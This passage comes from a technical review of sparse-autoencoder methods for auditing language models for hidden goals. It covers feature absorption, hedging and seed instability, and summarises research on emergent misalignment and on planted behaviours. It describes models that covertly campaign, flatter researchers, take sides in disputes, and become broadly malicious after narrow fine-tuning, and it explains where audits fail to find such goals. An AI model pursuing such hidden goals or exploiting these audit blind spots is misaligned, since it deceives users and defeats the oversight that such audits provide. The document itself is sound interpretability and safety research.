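The mixed latent has a value of 1.20 on grader tokens and 0.97 on the others. If the features' strengths vary little, grader passages will fill the top of its list, and a reader may think a general wish for approval is specific to graders, which is the opposite of the mistake that absorption causes.

Hedging doesn't need one feature to lie within another. If two features merely tend to occur together, the latent for one can pick up part of the other, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend to avoid each other, the latent picks up a negative part, and the penalty doesn't prevent that. (*HiPACE* (2026) describes hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, but in Chanin and colleagues' account that mismatch is a sign of absorption, and hedging changes both directions alike.)

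To measure hedging in real dictionaries, they added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. The shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank with width but was still above chance at 65,536 latents. So a narrower dictionary has less absorption and more hedging, and any dictionary with fewer latents than there are features will probably have some of both.

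### Merging when L0 is wrong

An L0 that is too low can cause the same kind of mixing even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial data from 50 features, with 11 active at a time on average. A dictionary with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moved away from the true features, because a latent that mixes several correlated features can partly reconstruct those whose own latents aren't allowed to be active.

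When L0 was too low, every latent was affected. For example, a "French poetry" latent could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two subjects rarely appear together. With an L0 of 18, the dictionary was also distorted, but many of its latents were still correct. The paper concludes from tests on Gemma 2 2B that most dictionaries in common use have too low an L0.

The usual way to choose between dictionaries, comparing reconstruction at equal L0, can therefore favour the wrong one. An auditor who picks the dictionary with the best FVU at an L0 of 20 may get the one that mixes features most.

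Wide dictionaries can also merge independent features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, using two at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one at a time, so sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". A dictionary could similarly divide a goal by the situations in which the model pursues it, with latents such as "flattery in a medical conversation" and no latent for flattery in general.

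### There is no single correct dictionary

If a dictionary listed the model's real features, two training runs on the same data should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this with nine dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each. All nine were trained on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a very small model, but started from different random values. A latent counted as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other dictionary. Two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine.

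Some of the latents that appeared in only one dictionary were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 for accuracy, but its closest match in a second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare goal. Overlap also fell as dictionaries got wider, and it was lower for TopK dictionaries than for ones with a sparsity penalty. This may be why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed.

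A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), gives a more reassuring result. Across 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on GPT-2, a latent reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because the later study used narrower dictionaries and a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones, their labels more often described fragments of words, and deleting them did little damage to the model's predictions.

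Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space. Each run seems to divide the region differently. A goal in that region would be present in every dictionary, but it might have a clean latent in one and be spread across several latents in another. Their finding that unstable latents matter little also comes from an average over tokens, which would hide a rare goal.

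Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary contains a smaller one plus extra detail. Their method, stitching, inserts latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent is novel. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, and the new latent should replace the ones that covered it. Because testing every combination would take too long, they sorted the larger dictionary's latents by whether their cosine similarity to the closest direction in the smaller dictionary was at least 0.7.

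In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29 and the larger's was 2.52. The other 879 latents mostly carried similar information more sparsely, and some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once.

They then trained a second dictionary, a meta-dictionary, on the decoder directions of the first dictionary's 49,152 latents. It described each direction as a combination of about four out of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.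 The decomposition is only partial, since it explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionaries don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. They recommend choosing a dictionary's width to suit the task. An auditor who doesn't know the model's goal also doesn't know which width is best for finding it, so there is good reason to use several.

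### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training so that general latents have to do their own work. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the nested Russian dolls, is a series of dictionaries in which each contains all the smaller ones. Theirs had widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each has to rebuild the activation vector with only its own latents, and the loss adds up all the errors:

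$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (They also add a small term to keep latents from dying.)

Suppose the general approval latent in the toy case is in the smallest dictionary and the grader latent is only in the largest. If the general latent does not fire on grader tokens, the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of $f_1 + f_2$ on those tokens, and its error is 2 per token instead of 1. Absorption now adds 0.02 to the reconstruction loss, so it lowers the total loss only if the sparsity penalty is heavy.

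On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues compared it with BatchTopK:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | 1 | About 1.5 |

The labels of the two kinds were about equally accurate. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, also found that Matryoshka dictionaries were much better at separating concepts and slightly worse at reconstruction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same trade-off on artificial data with known features. Matryoshka dictionaries did less well there at low L0, apparently because many of their latents were dead.

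The main drawback of Matryoshka dictionaries is hedging. The smallest dictionary is very narrow, so its general latents pick up parts of the features that have no latent at that level, as in the single-latent example. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues say that Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging. They suggest tuning each level's weight in the loss to balance the two problems better, though both remain.

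This trade seems worth making for an audit. A general latent that contains a little of something else is still active when it should be, and an auditor can notice that mixture more easily than a latent that fails to activate. The trade may also require no extra work, since *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries already use a Matryoshka loss.

Other repairs change how the dictionary is trained. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary to pick latents consistently across inputs. Both report less absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps a core of latents from earlier training runs. It matches or beats an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary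 on absorption, but its labels became much less accurate when very few latents were active.

### Reading several dictionaries together

An auditor can also keep ordinary dictionaries and compare several widths. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words in a dictionary of 300 latents that was active on "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent had absorbed that case. Either dictionary alone is misleading, but comparing them shows that the model treats Lily as a female name.

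*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) says that the cost of training a full set of dictionaries limits research outside industry. Much of that cost comes from covering every layer. At a single layer, training the smaller widths adds little computation to training the largest. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. If computation is proportional to width times tokens, the largest takes 256 times as much as the smallest. Training one dictionary at every doubling in between would take about half as much computation as the largest, and training only those with 16,000 and 65,000 latents would take less than 4% as much. Reading the smaller dictionaries is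 probably a greater burden than training them.

Training dictionaries with several random seeds can also help. If each run has a 30% chance of producing a clean latent for a goal, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one, but they take five times as much training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An auditor should also pool the latents, but keep those that appeared only once.

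### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to choose L0 without knowing the true features. If latents contain bits of the same correlated features, their directions overlap, so the average overlap between all pairs of the $h$ latents should be smallest at the right L0:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

On artificial data the minimum was at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B it coincided with the L0 at which small sets of latents worked best as probes. The method requires one training run for each L0 the auditor tries. If there is time for only one run, it is safer to start with a high L0 and lower it during training. In the test with a true L0 of 11, a run that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered.

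The first-letter experiments are also a reason to use a higher L0 in audits. Latents in very sparse dictionaries had few false positives but missed many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries missed few words but had many false positives. Misses are worse for an auditor, who can read and discard a false positive but has nothing to read when a latent fails to activate. The letter latents were best overall at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half.

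### Checks for latents that look right

**An auditor can test whether a latent is active everywhere its label applies.** The auditor writes passages that literally fit the label in many different situations and lists the ones where the latent is inactive. For "seeks approval" these should include users, customers, officials, automatic graders and other models. If the latent misses a fifth of cases, as in the toy example, 30 randomly chosen passages will almost certainly reveal it. If it misses only 1%, a 95% chance of finding a miss takes about 300 passages, so the variety of passages matters more than their number. The label itself may be wrong, so the auditor should first check that the latent is active on most ordinary cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4, which is a low bar for an audit.

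**Checking which latents are active instead.** On each passage where the latent is inactive, the auditor can multiply each active latent's value by the cosine between its direction and the inactive latent's, then rank the active latents by the result. In the "short" example, this would have put the latent for that word first, even though its overlap was small. The auditor can then delete the top latent, with and without the component it shares with the inactive one, to test whether that component affects the model's behaviour. A linear probe trained on the other passages can separately test whether the property is present.

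**This check compares encoder and decoder directions.** In the toy case, the decoder directions of the general latent and the grader latent have a cosine of 0.71, but the general latent's encoder direction, $f_1 - f_2$, is perpendicular to the grader latent's decoder direction. A computer can search all pairs of latents for this pattern without labelled text. Chanin and colleagues suggest using the asymmetry to detect absorption but warn that it may have other causes, so a match is only a reason to run the first two checks on that pair.

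**Adding latents and training further** can reveal hedging. Comparing a latent's encoder and decoder directions can't, because hedging changes both alike. The auditor adds a few dozen latents to a copy of the dictionary and trains it further on text from the situations that matter. A latent that contained part of another feature should then change direction towards one of the new latents. Training a second copy on the same text without the new latents shows how much the latent would have changed anyway.

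An auditor can group latents with similar directions into families, add up each family's activity and rank the families. The cosine similarity threshold for grouping should be below the 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used to match GPT-2 dictionaries, since two narrow latents that are each half "approval" and otherwise unrelated have a cosine of only 0.5. When a latent belongs to several families, the auditor can use a meta-dictionary instead. If the latents for praising poems, softening criticism and giving in to objections share one meta-latent, the auditor can compare the passages where they are active and look for a common motive.

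## Goals spread over many features or stored in none

The narrow latents of a split feature share a direction, so an auditor who has found one of them can look for the rest. Some goals can't be traced this way. A goal can consist of small changes in hundreds of unrelated latents, take a form that latents can't express, or be a habit of the model for which no feature exists.

### Small shifts in many latents

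Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's activations by a vector of length 1. An auditor ranks the latents by how much each one rose, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a single latent carries the whole shift, it rises by ten standard deviations. If 400 latents with perpendicular directions share the shift equally, each rises by only 0.05, or half a standard deviation, because 400 × 0.05² = 1.

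With $k$ latents, each moves by $1/\sqrt{k}$. Assuming the noise follows a bell curve, the table shows how many of them would rank in the top 1,000 of 2.1 million latents, the cut-off OpenAI's researchers used.

| Latents sharing the shift | Shift in each | Standard deviations | Expected number in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
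| 400 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the last row, one of the 400 latents is on the list, and nothing distinguishes it from the 999 others that are there by chance.

A wish for approval could plausibly be spread over many features. Broad training might make a model praise and hedge slightly more and apologise slightly sooner, with a separate latent for each habit and no direction in common. Grouping latents by direction wouldn't then help to find the wish.

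With 100 times as many transcripts, the random error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and a shift of 0.05 is then five standard deviations. But more data can't remove real changes that have nothing to do with the goal, and fine-tuning causes many of those. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell the most still concerned things like prompt structure and conversation layout.

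Adding latents together works better if the auditor can guess which ones belong together. The 400 shifts add up to 20 and the noise in the sum is only 2, so the total shift is again ten standard deviations. The guess can be rough. If the group includes the right 400, the shift is still 6.3 standard deviations with 1,000 latents, but it falls to 2 with 10,000. An auditor could build such groups from labels, for example by taking every latent that has to do with praise, apology or agreement.

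A plain sum fails if some of the latents rise while others fall, because the changes cancel. Summing the squared shifts avoids this, but gives only 3.5 standard deviations with exactly the right 400 latents and 2.2 with the group of 1,000.

### Shapes that a latent can't match

A latent responds to one direction, and some concepts need more than one. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, mention dates, which models can arrange in a circle. Suppose a model places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle, starting with Monday. Four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, can rebuild all seven days exactly. A reader would label them "Sunday to Tuesday", "Tuesday to Thursday", "Wednesday to Saturday" and "Friday to Sunday". No latent stands for a single weekday, and none shows that the days form a cycle, which the model would use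 to work out what comes three days after Friday.

A concept can also depend on how strongly a direction is active. Suppose a model secretly campaigns for a political party and stores each user's support for it along one direction, at strength 1 for opponents, 2 for undecided users and 3 for supporters. It tries to persuade only the undecided. In an ordinary dictionary, any latent that reads this direction and is active at 2 is even more active at 3. Its top passages would all come from supporters, and it would be labeled "support for the party". A latent that points the other way would pick out opponents, so no single latent would pick out the undecided users.

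Hindupur and colleagues prove a general version of this. The ReLU function in a standard SAE switches a latent on for everything on one side of a flat boundary, and so does JumpReLU, a variant that keeps a latent at zero until it passes its own threshold. Both therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents, which suits concepts that lie in clearly different directions and need about the same number of latents each. In the campaign example, all three groups of users lie in the same direction, so neither assumption about separation holds.

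They then designed a dictionary, SpaDE, that measures how far an activation vector is from a set of learned points $w_i$:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2\big)$$

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and sets the smallest to zero. In the campaign example, with learned points at 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, an undecided user has squared distances of 1, 0 and 1. Sparsemax turns the negatives of these distances into 0, 1 and 0, so exactly one latent is active, and it is active only for undecided users.

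On artificial clusters of points, ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries did badly on concepts that no flat boundary separates. TopK had high error on concepts that needed more dimensions than the number of latents it allowed to be active. SpaDE handled both kinds of concept. The same weaknesses appeared in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't test a large language model. Nobody knows how many goals have shapes like these. Michaud and colleagues' work on curved features suggests that dictionaries may handle many of them tolerably but split them across several features.

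Hindupur and colleagues warn that changing a dictionary's design can hide concepts as well as reveal them, and they don't claim that one design is best for everything. They also think that the usual comparison, reconstruction against sparsity, doesn't show which concepts a dictionary recovers. So an auditor with computing time to spare should probably train a second kind of dictionary on the same activations before training a wider one of the first kind. Reading latents in pairs also helps. In the campaign example, an ordinary dictionary might have one latent that switches on above 1.5 and another that switches on above 2.5, and the undecided users are those for whom only the first is active.

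### Goals that form at another layer

Each layer adds to the activation vector it receives, so a dictionary trained at one layer can't contain anything that later layers compute. If one layer recognises that a user is undecided and a later one picks the argument to use, a dictionary trained at the earlier layer contains only the first part of the goal.

Vetter and colleagues used dictionaries at nine layers across four open models. Latents about prompt structure dominated the changes in the early layers, and latents about output format dominated them in the later layers. Every latent that caused misbehaviour when they steered with it came from a single middle layer in each model. They did most of their steering at those layers, though, so the result is weak evidence that the other layers contained nothing useful. It does suggest starting with a middle layer when there is money for only one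 dictionary. Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope cover every layer of some models, so an auditor can at least check whether the candidates from one layer resemble latents in the next.

### Goals stored in no feature

The remedies so far assume that the goal is among the model's features. This assumption rests on the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that a model's computation consists entirely of directions, each with a meaning that a person could understand on its own. If that were true, a complete list of features would fully describe the model, and an auditor could check each feature for danger.

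Plenty of evidence supports the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, but it doesn't show that they represent everything that way. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a clear job but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A model may have variables like that, and nobody could label them by reading passages of text.

A more basic objection is that a system can know how to do something without representing what it knows. Suppose a chess-playing network moves its knights correctly. It could look up a stored rule, but it would then need a way to apply that rule. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, the explanation would never end. At some point the network must act correctly without consulting a rule, and it could do so from the start. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Similarly,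 animals behave in ways that spread their genes, though most have no representation of that aim.

This changes how to read the earlier evidence from Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs that Claude could list. The other boroughs may have features that the dictionary was too small to hold. Alternatively, Claude may produce some of the names without any feature for them, in which case no dictionary would have latents for those boroughs.

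### The chess program and its queen

Dennett's example for goals is a chess program. Its rival's designer said of it, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was a useful thing to know, because one could count on chasing the queen around the board, yet nothing in the program amounted to "get the queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked out several ways in which this could happen:

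- **The program builds the goal as it plays.** It might have a rule to bring out the highest-rated piece whenever certain conditions hold. The conditions tend to hold early, when that piece is the queen.
- **The order of steps produces it.** The program considers low-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. It scores aggressive moves highly, and few early moves are aggressive, so it reaches the queen too soon.
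- **The opponents produce it.** The program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond in a way that forces the queen out to protect the knights. Cummins compares this to directions like "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", which lead to a house without any mention of its address.
- **The program follows a rule without representing it.** It contains the instruction to bring out the queen early and simply carries it out, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

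Cummins set the first possibility aside as uninteresting because the goal then exists while the program runs, but for an auditor it is the best case. The table gives an invented language-model counterpart for each possibility.

| Source of the behaviour | Example in a language model | What a dictionary could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal built during use | The model works out who in the conversation has most power and sets out to please them | A latent for pleasing that person, if the text includes such conversations |
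| Order of steps | The model considers disagreeing only if no agreeable answer seems good enough | Latents for judging answers, and none for wanting to agree |
| Other people's behaviour | The model aims for long conversations, and anxious users write most when it feeds their fears | Nothing about fear as an aim |
| Rule followed but not represented | The model takes one side whenever a territorial dispute comes up | A latent for territorial disputes, and none for the preference |

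In the last row, the auditor can still steer with the latent for territorial disputes. This should make the model behave as if a dispute had come up, and its answers would then show the bias. But the latent's label gives no reason to expect a bias, so the auditor would find it this way only by testing what the model does when each important situation latent is active, as well as reading what the latent is about. In the example with anxious users, only tests with realistic users would reveal the pattern.

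### How far the argument reaches

The chess program shows that a system can act on a goal without representing it anywhere. It doesn't show that the goals auditors worry about most are also unrepresented, and there is some reason to think they are represented.

Cummins contrasts a novice, who knows that an unplugged appliance won't start and infers that the plug needs checking, with an expert, who just checks the plug. Cummins points out that the two will make different kinds of errors, because only the novice has to reason about what to do. The same contrast applies to goals. A model that favours one country through a fixed set of habits doesn't need to represent the outcome, but the habits may fail in situations unlike those in training. A model that finds a new way to help that country when the usual way is blocked has to compare options by their outcomes, which seems hard to do without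 some representation of the outcome. A dictionary may therefore have better odds of finding flexible goals than the chess program suggests, and those are also the goals that would do the most damage in a capable agent.

Chess engines are a counterexample. An engine that searches many positions is very flexible, yet its reason for preferring one move may exist only in the combined results of the search. Even so, the engine assigns explicit values to positions. A language model is unlikely to run such a large search while producing a single token. It may do something similar over pages of written reasoning, but an auditor can read those.

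A tacit goal also changes the activations. The model computes its next word from the activation vector at the last layer, so a habit that changes what the model writes must change that vector on the tokens where the habit acts. An auditor with an earlier copy of the model can find those tokens, but won't find a latent whose label describes the goal.

The argument therefore only slightly weakens the case of an auditor who has found a suspicious latent and confirmed it by steering, but it undermines the conclusion that a model has no bad goals when the only evidence is that none appear in a complete list of its latents.

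### A broad misbehaviour in a few latents

The best evidence that goals can be concentrated in a few features is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study of how training GPT-4o on bad examples in a narrow domain makes it broadly malicious, a change so general that one might reasonably have expected it to be spread throughout the model.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. They also used insecure code. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

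They ranked the latents by the average rise in activation across nine misaligned models, eight fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, using 44 prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation vector. They tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on the 40 latents with the strongest effect and kept the ten below. For a second ranking, they used 100 examples from each model's own fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

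| Latent | Rank on prompts that bring out the misbehaviour | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
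| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

Most of these are very high ranks for a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. The rise in the toxic-persona latent also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, this latent rose with as little as 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

Steering the misaligned models away from the latent reduced their misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. It calls steering a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

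Vetter and colleagues reproduced the main result on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Only 7% to 27% of latents changed, and a small share of those accounted for most of the change. From each model's top 200 latents, they chose about 30 whose labels suggested bad behaviour or its opposite, and about a fifth of these induced misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one Gemma 3 latent, for prompts that try to turn the assistant "evil", made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful advice had reached at most 35%. When they steered with latents chosen at random from the same 200, misaligned answers averaged 0.2% or less.

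### Why a strong latent may not carry the whole goal

A model that has learned a behaviour doesn't necessarily rely on a latent that can produce it. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned model is a better test, and the results are mixed. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the latents that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't reliably remove it when subtracted, though subtracting a different Gemma 2 latent brought the rate down to about 1%. Wang and colleagues found that each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviours, and that steering with a single latent didn't exactly reproduce any of these mixtures.

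OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after the bad fine-tuning. Steering several of them back up realigned the models, though pushing many of the best ones down had only a limited ability to cause misalignment. An auditor who ranks latents only by how much they rose would miss all of these latents. In another follow-up, OpenAI found many latents that steer models towards or away from misalignment.

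The misbehaviour seems to involve between ten and a few hundred latents, a few of them much stronger than the rest. That is far more concentrated than the 400 equal shifts in the arithmetic above, which is good news for auditors. But this is only one kind of misbehaviour, and if Wang and colleagues are right, GPT-4o already had the toxic characters behind it before the fine-tuning. A goal that doesn't draw on an existing character could be represented quite differently.

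How much a latent rose was also a poor guide to its effect. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the two, and in OpenAI's ranking, nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent did not make the final ten. Labels helped, but only because the researchers knew what sort of behaviour they were looking for.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers deliberately trained these models on a few thousand examples that all make the same kind of mistake. Goals that emerge by accident from ordinary training may be harder to see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on this, from 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave bad advice, some hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to love cats from training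 on number sequences.

They compared each model's activations with those of its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference. This needs no dictionary, and it keeps the whole shift in one vector even when many latents share it. To interpret the vector, they inserted it into a short prompt that makes a model name whatever the vector resembles, and they also steered the fine-tuned model with it to see what it would write about. For the model with a preference for cats, "cat" was among the top words.

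They then gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to the models.

| Agent | Identified the broad subject | Also identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% of models | 30% |
| Only chat, with 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Even with no prompts at all, the agent with activation differences identified the subject for 82% of the models.

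Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that replacing almost any direction did some damage.

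Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning documents removed most of the trace. One web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agents' descriptions no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5. Mixing also weakened the false facts the researchers had planted in the Llama model, while the other two models kept more of theirs. Broad fine-tuning of the sort that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

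### Whether natural goals are more spread out

The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that natural goals are spread thinly over many features and planted ones aren't. An average difference on unrelated text measures how far a model leans towards something *all the time*, not how many features a goal uses. A natural goal could sit in one strong latent that is active only in the right situation. That latent would not show up in the first five tokens of a web page, but it would rank near the top on transcripts of that situation. Chat training may also not have given those models a hidden goal.

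Still, Minder and colleagues expect that realistic training, with varied data and several objectives, would give weaker and more distributed signals. The persona study has similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues say that misaligned representations should be among the most obvious changes after training on such a narrow dataset. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, the toxic-persona latent's activation barely changed, and almost no misalignment remained once they excluded models that had become incoherent. Vetter and colleagues also got clear changes in behaviour by training on instructions and answers written by a language model, but not reliably by training on human-written documents with the same content. The persona result may be so clean partly because machine-written training data is uniform.

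The strongest counterevidence is the 5% mixture, where the latent rose even though 95% of the training data was good. But the researchers already knew which latent to watch, and the good and bad data covered the same subject. Nobody seems to have checked whether the latent would still rank in the top 100 if most of the training were on unrelated tasks.

That experiment would take little compute compared with training the dictionary, and it would show how quickly a concentrated goal becomes indistinguishable from noise. Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers planting a goal mix in as much unrelated data as they can while the model still learns the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues, who cite this result, trained half their models on equal parts demonstrations and ordinary conversations, and found them harder to audit than the models trained on synthetic documents.

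## Turning a list of features into goal hypotheses

An auditor can miss a model's goal even when the dictionary contains a clean latent for it. Nobody reads millions of latents, so auditors rank them and read only those near the top. They then have to guess what the model might do from only a short label for each latent. Sheshadri and colleagues took 50 latents for each token across AuditBench's 50 prompts. If each prompt and the instructions before it came to 40 tokens, the list would have 100,000 entries before any filtering.

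### Ranking by strongest activation

If a latent's direction has length 1, the latent's value is the length of the piece it adds to the activation vector. Sorting by value therefore puts the latents that add the largest pieces first, and these usually represent the subject and format of the text. Suppose someone asks about a territorial dispute, and a latent for maps and borders has a value of 30 while a latent for wanting one side to win has a value of 3. The preference latent ranks low even if 3 is its maximum. Dividing each value by the latent's usual maximum makes the two comparable, but it also raises the rank of latents whose maximum is tiny and whose activity is mostly noise, so both the raw and the scaled rankings are worth reading.

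The choice of prompts matters as much as the sorting. Most of AuditBench's prompts are questions about the model itself, such as what it is optimising for without its users' knowledge. A latent for a goal would be active on such a question only if the model represents the goal when asked about it. One of the planted behaviours is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. A generic prompt doesn't indicate that the user is an Anthropic researcher, and none of the tools that work on the model's internals helped to find this behaviour.

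Sheshadri and colleagues shortened the list by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filter it. They told it, among other things, to reject groups of latents about AI systems, the model's identity or the assistant's style of communication. This removes many irrelevant groups, since a chat model probably has many such latents active in every conversation. But the planted behaviours include flattery, growing enthusiasm and self-promotion, and the latents closest to these would probably describe the assistant's style or identity. Dropping the tokens whose latents share no theme can also discard useful evidence, because an odd combination of subjects may be the best clue to a hidden behaviour.

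### Ranking by contrast with control prompts

An auditor can instead run two sets of prompts through the model and rank latents by the difference in their average activity. Latents that are equally active in both sets cancel out, which removes most of the clutter but also removes any goal that is always active. For example, a model that flatters everyone will show no difference in flattery between questions about politics and questions about cooking.

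The latents that remain may respond to surface cues. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that researchers would pick out as "reasoning" features because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few tokens associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the latents across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

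Their explanation is that sparsity favours a stable cue that needs few directions over behaviour that varies a lot from case to case. Reasoning differs with every problem, while words like "therefore" recur. A wish for approval could be hard to capture for the same reason, because a model can please people in many ways but may use the phrase "great question" in most of them. An auditor can repeat the test by inserting the typical words into neutral text and by having a language model write passages that show the behaviour without those words. A latent that responds only to the words is a word detector, although it may still have led the auditor to the right transcripts.

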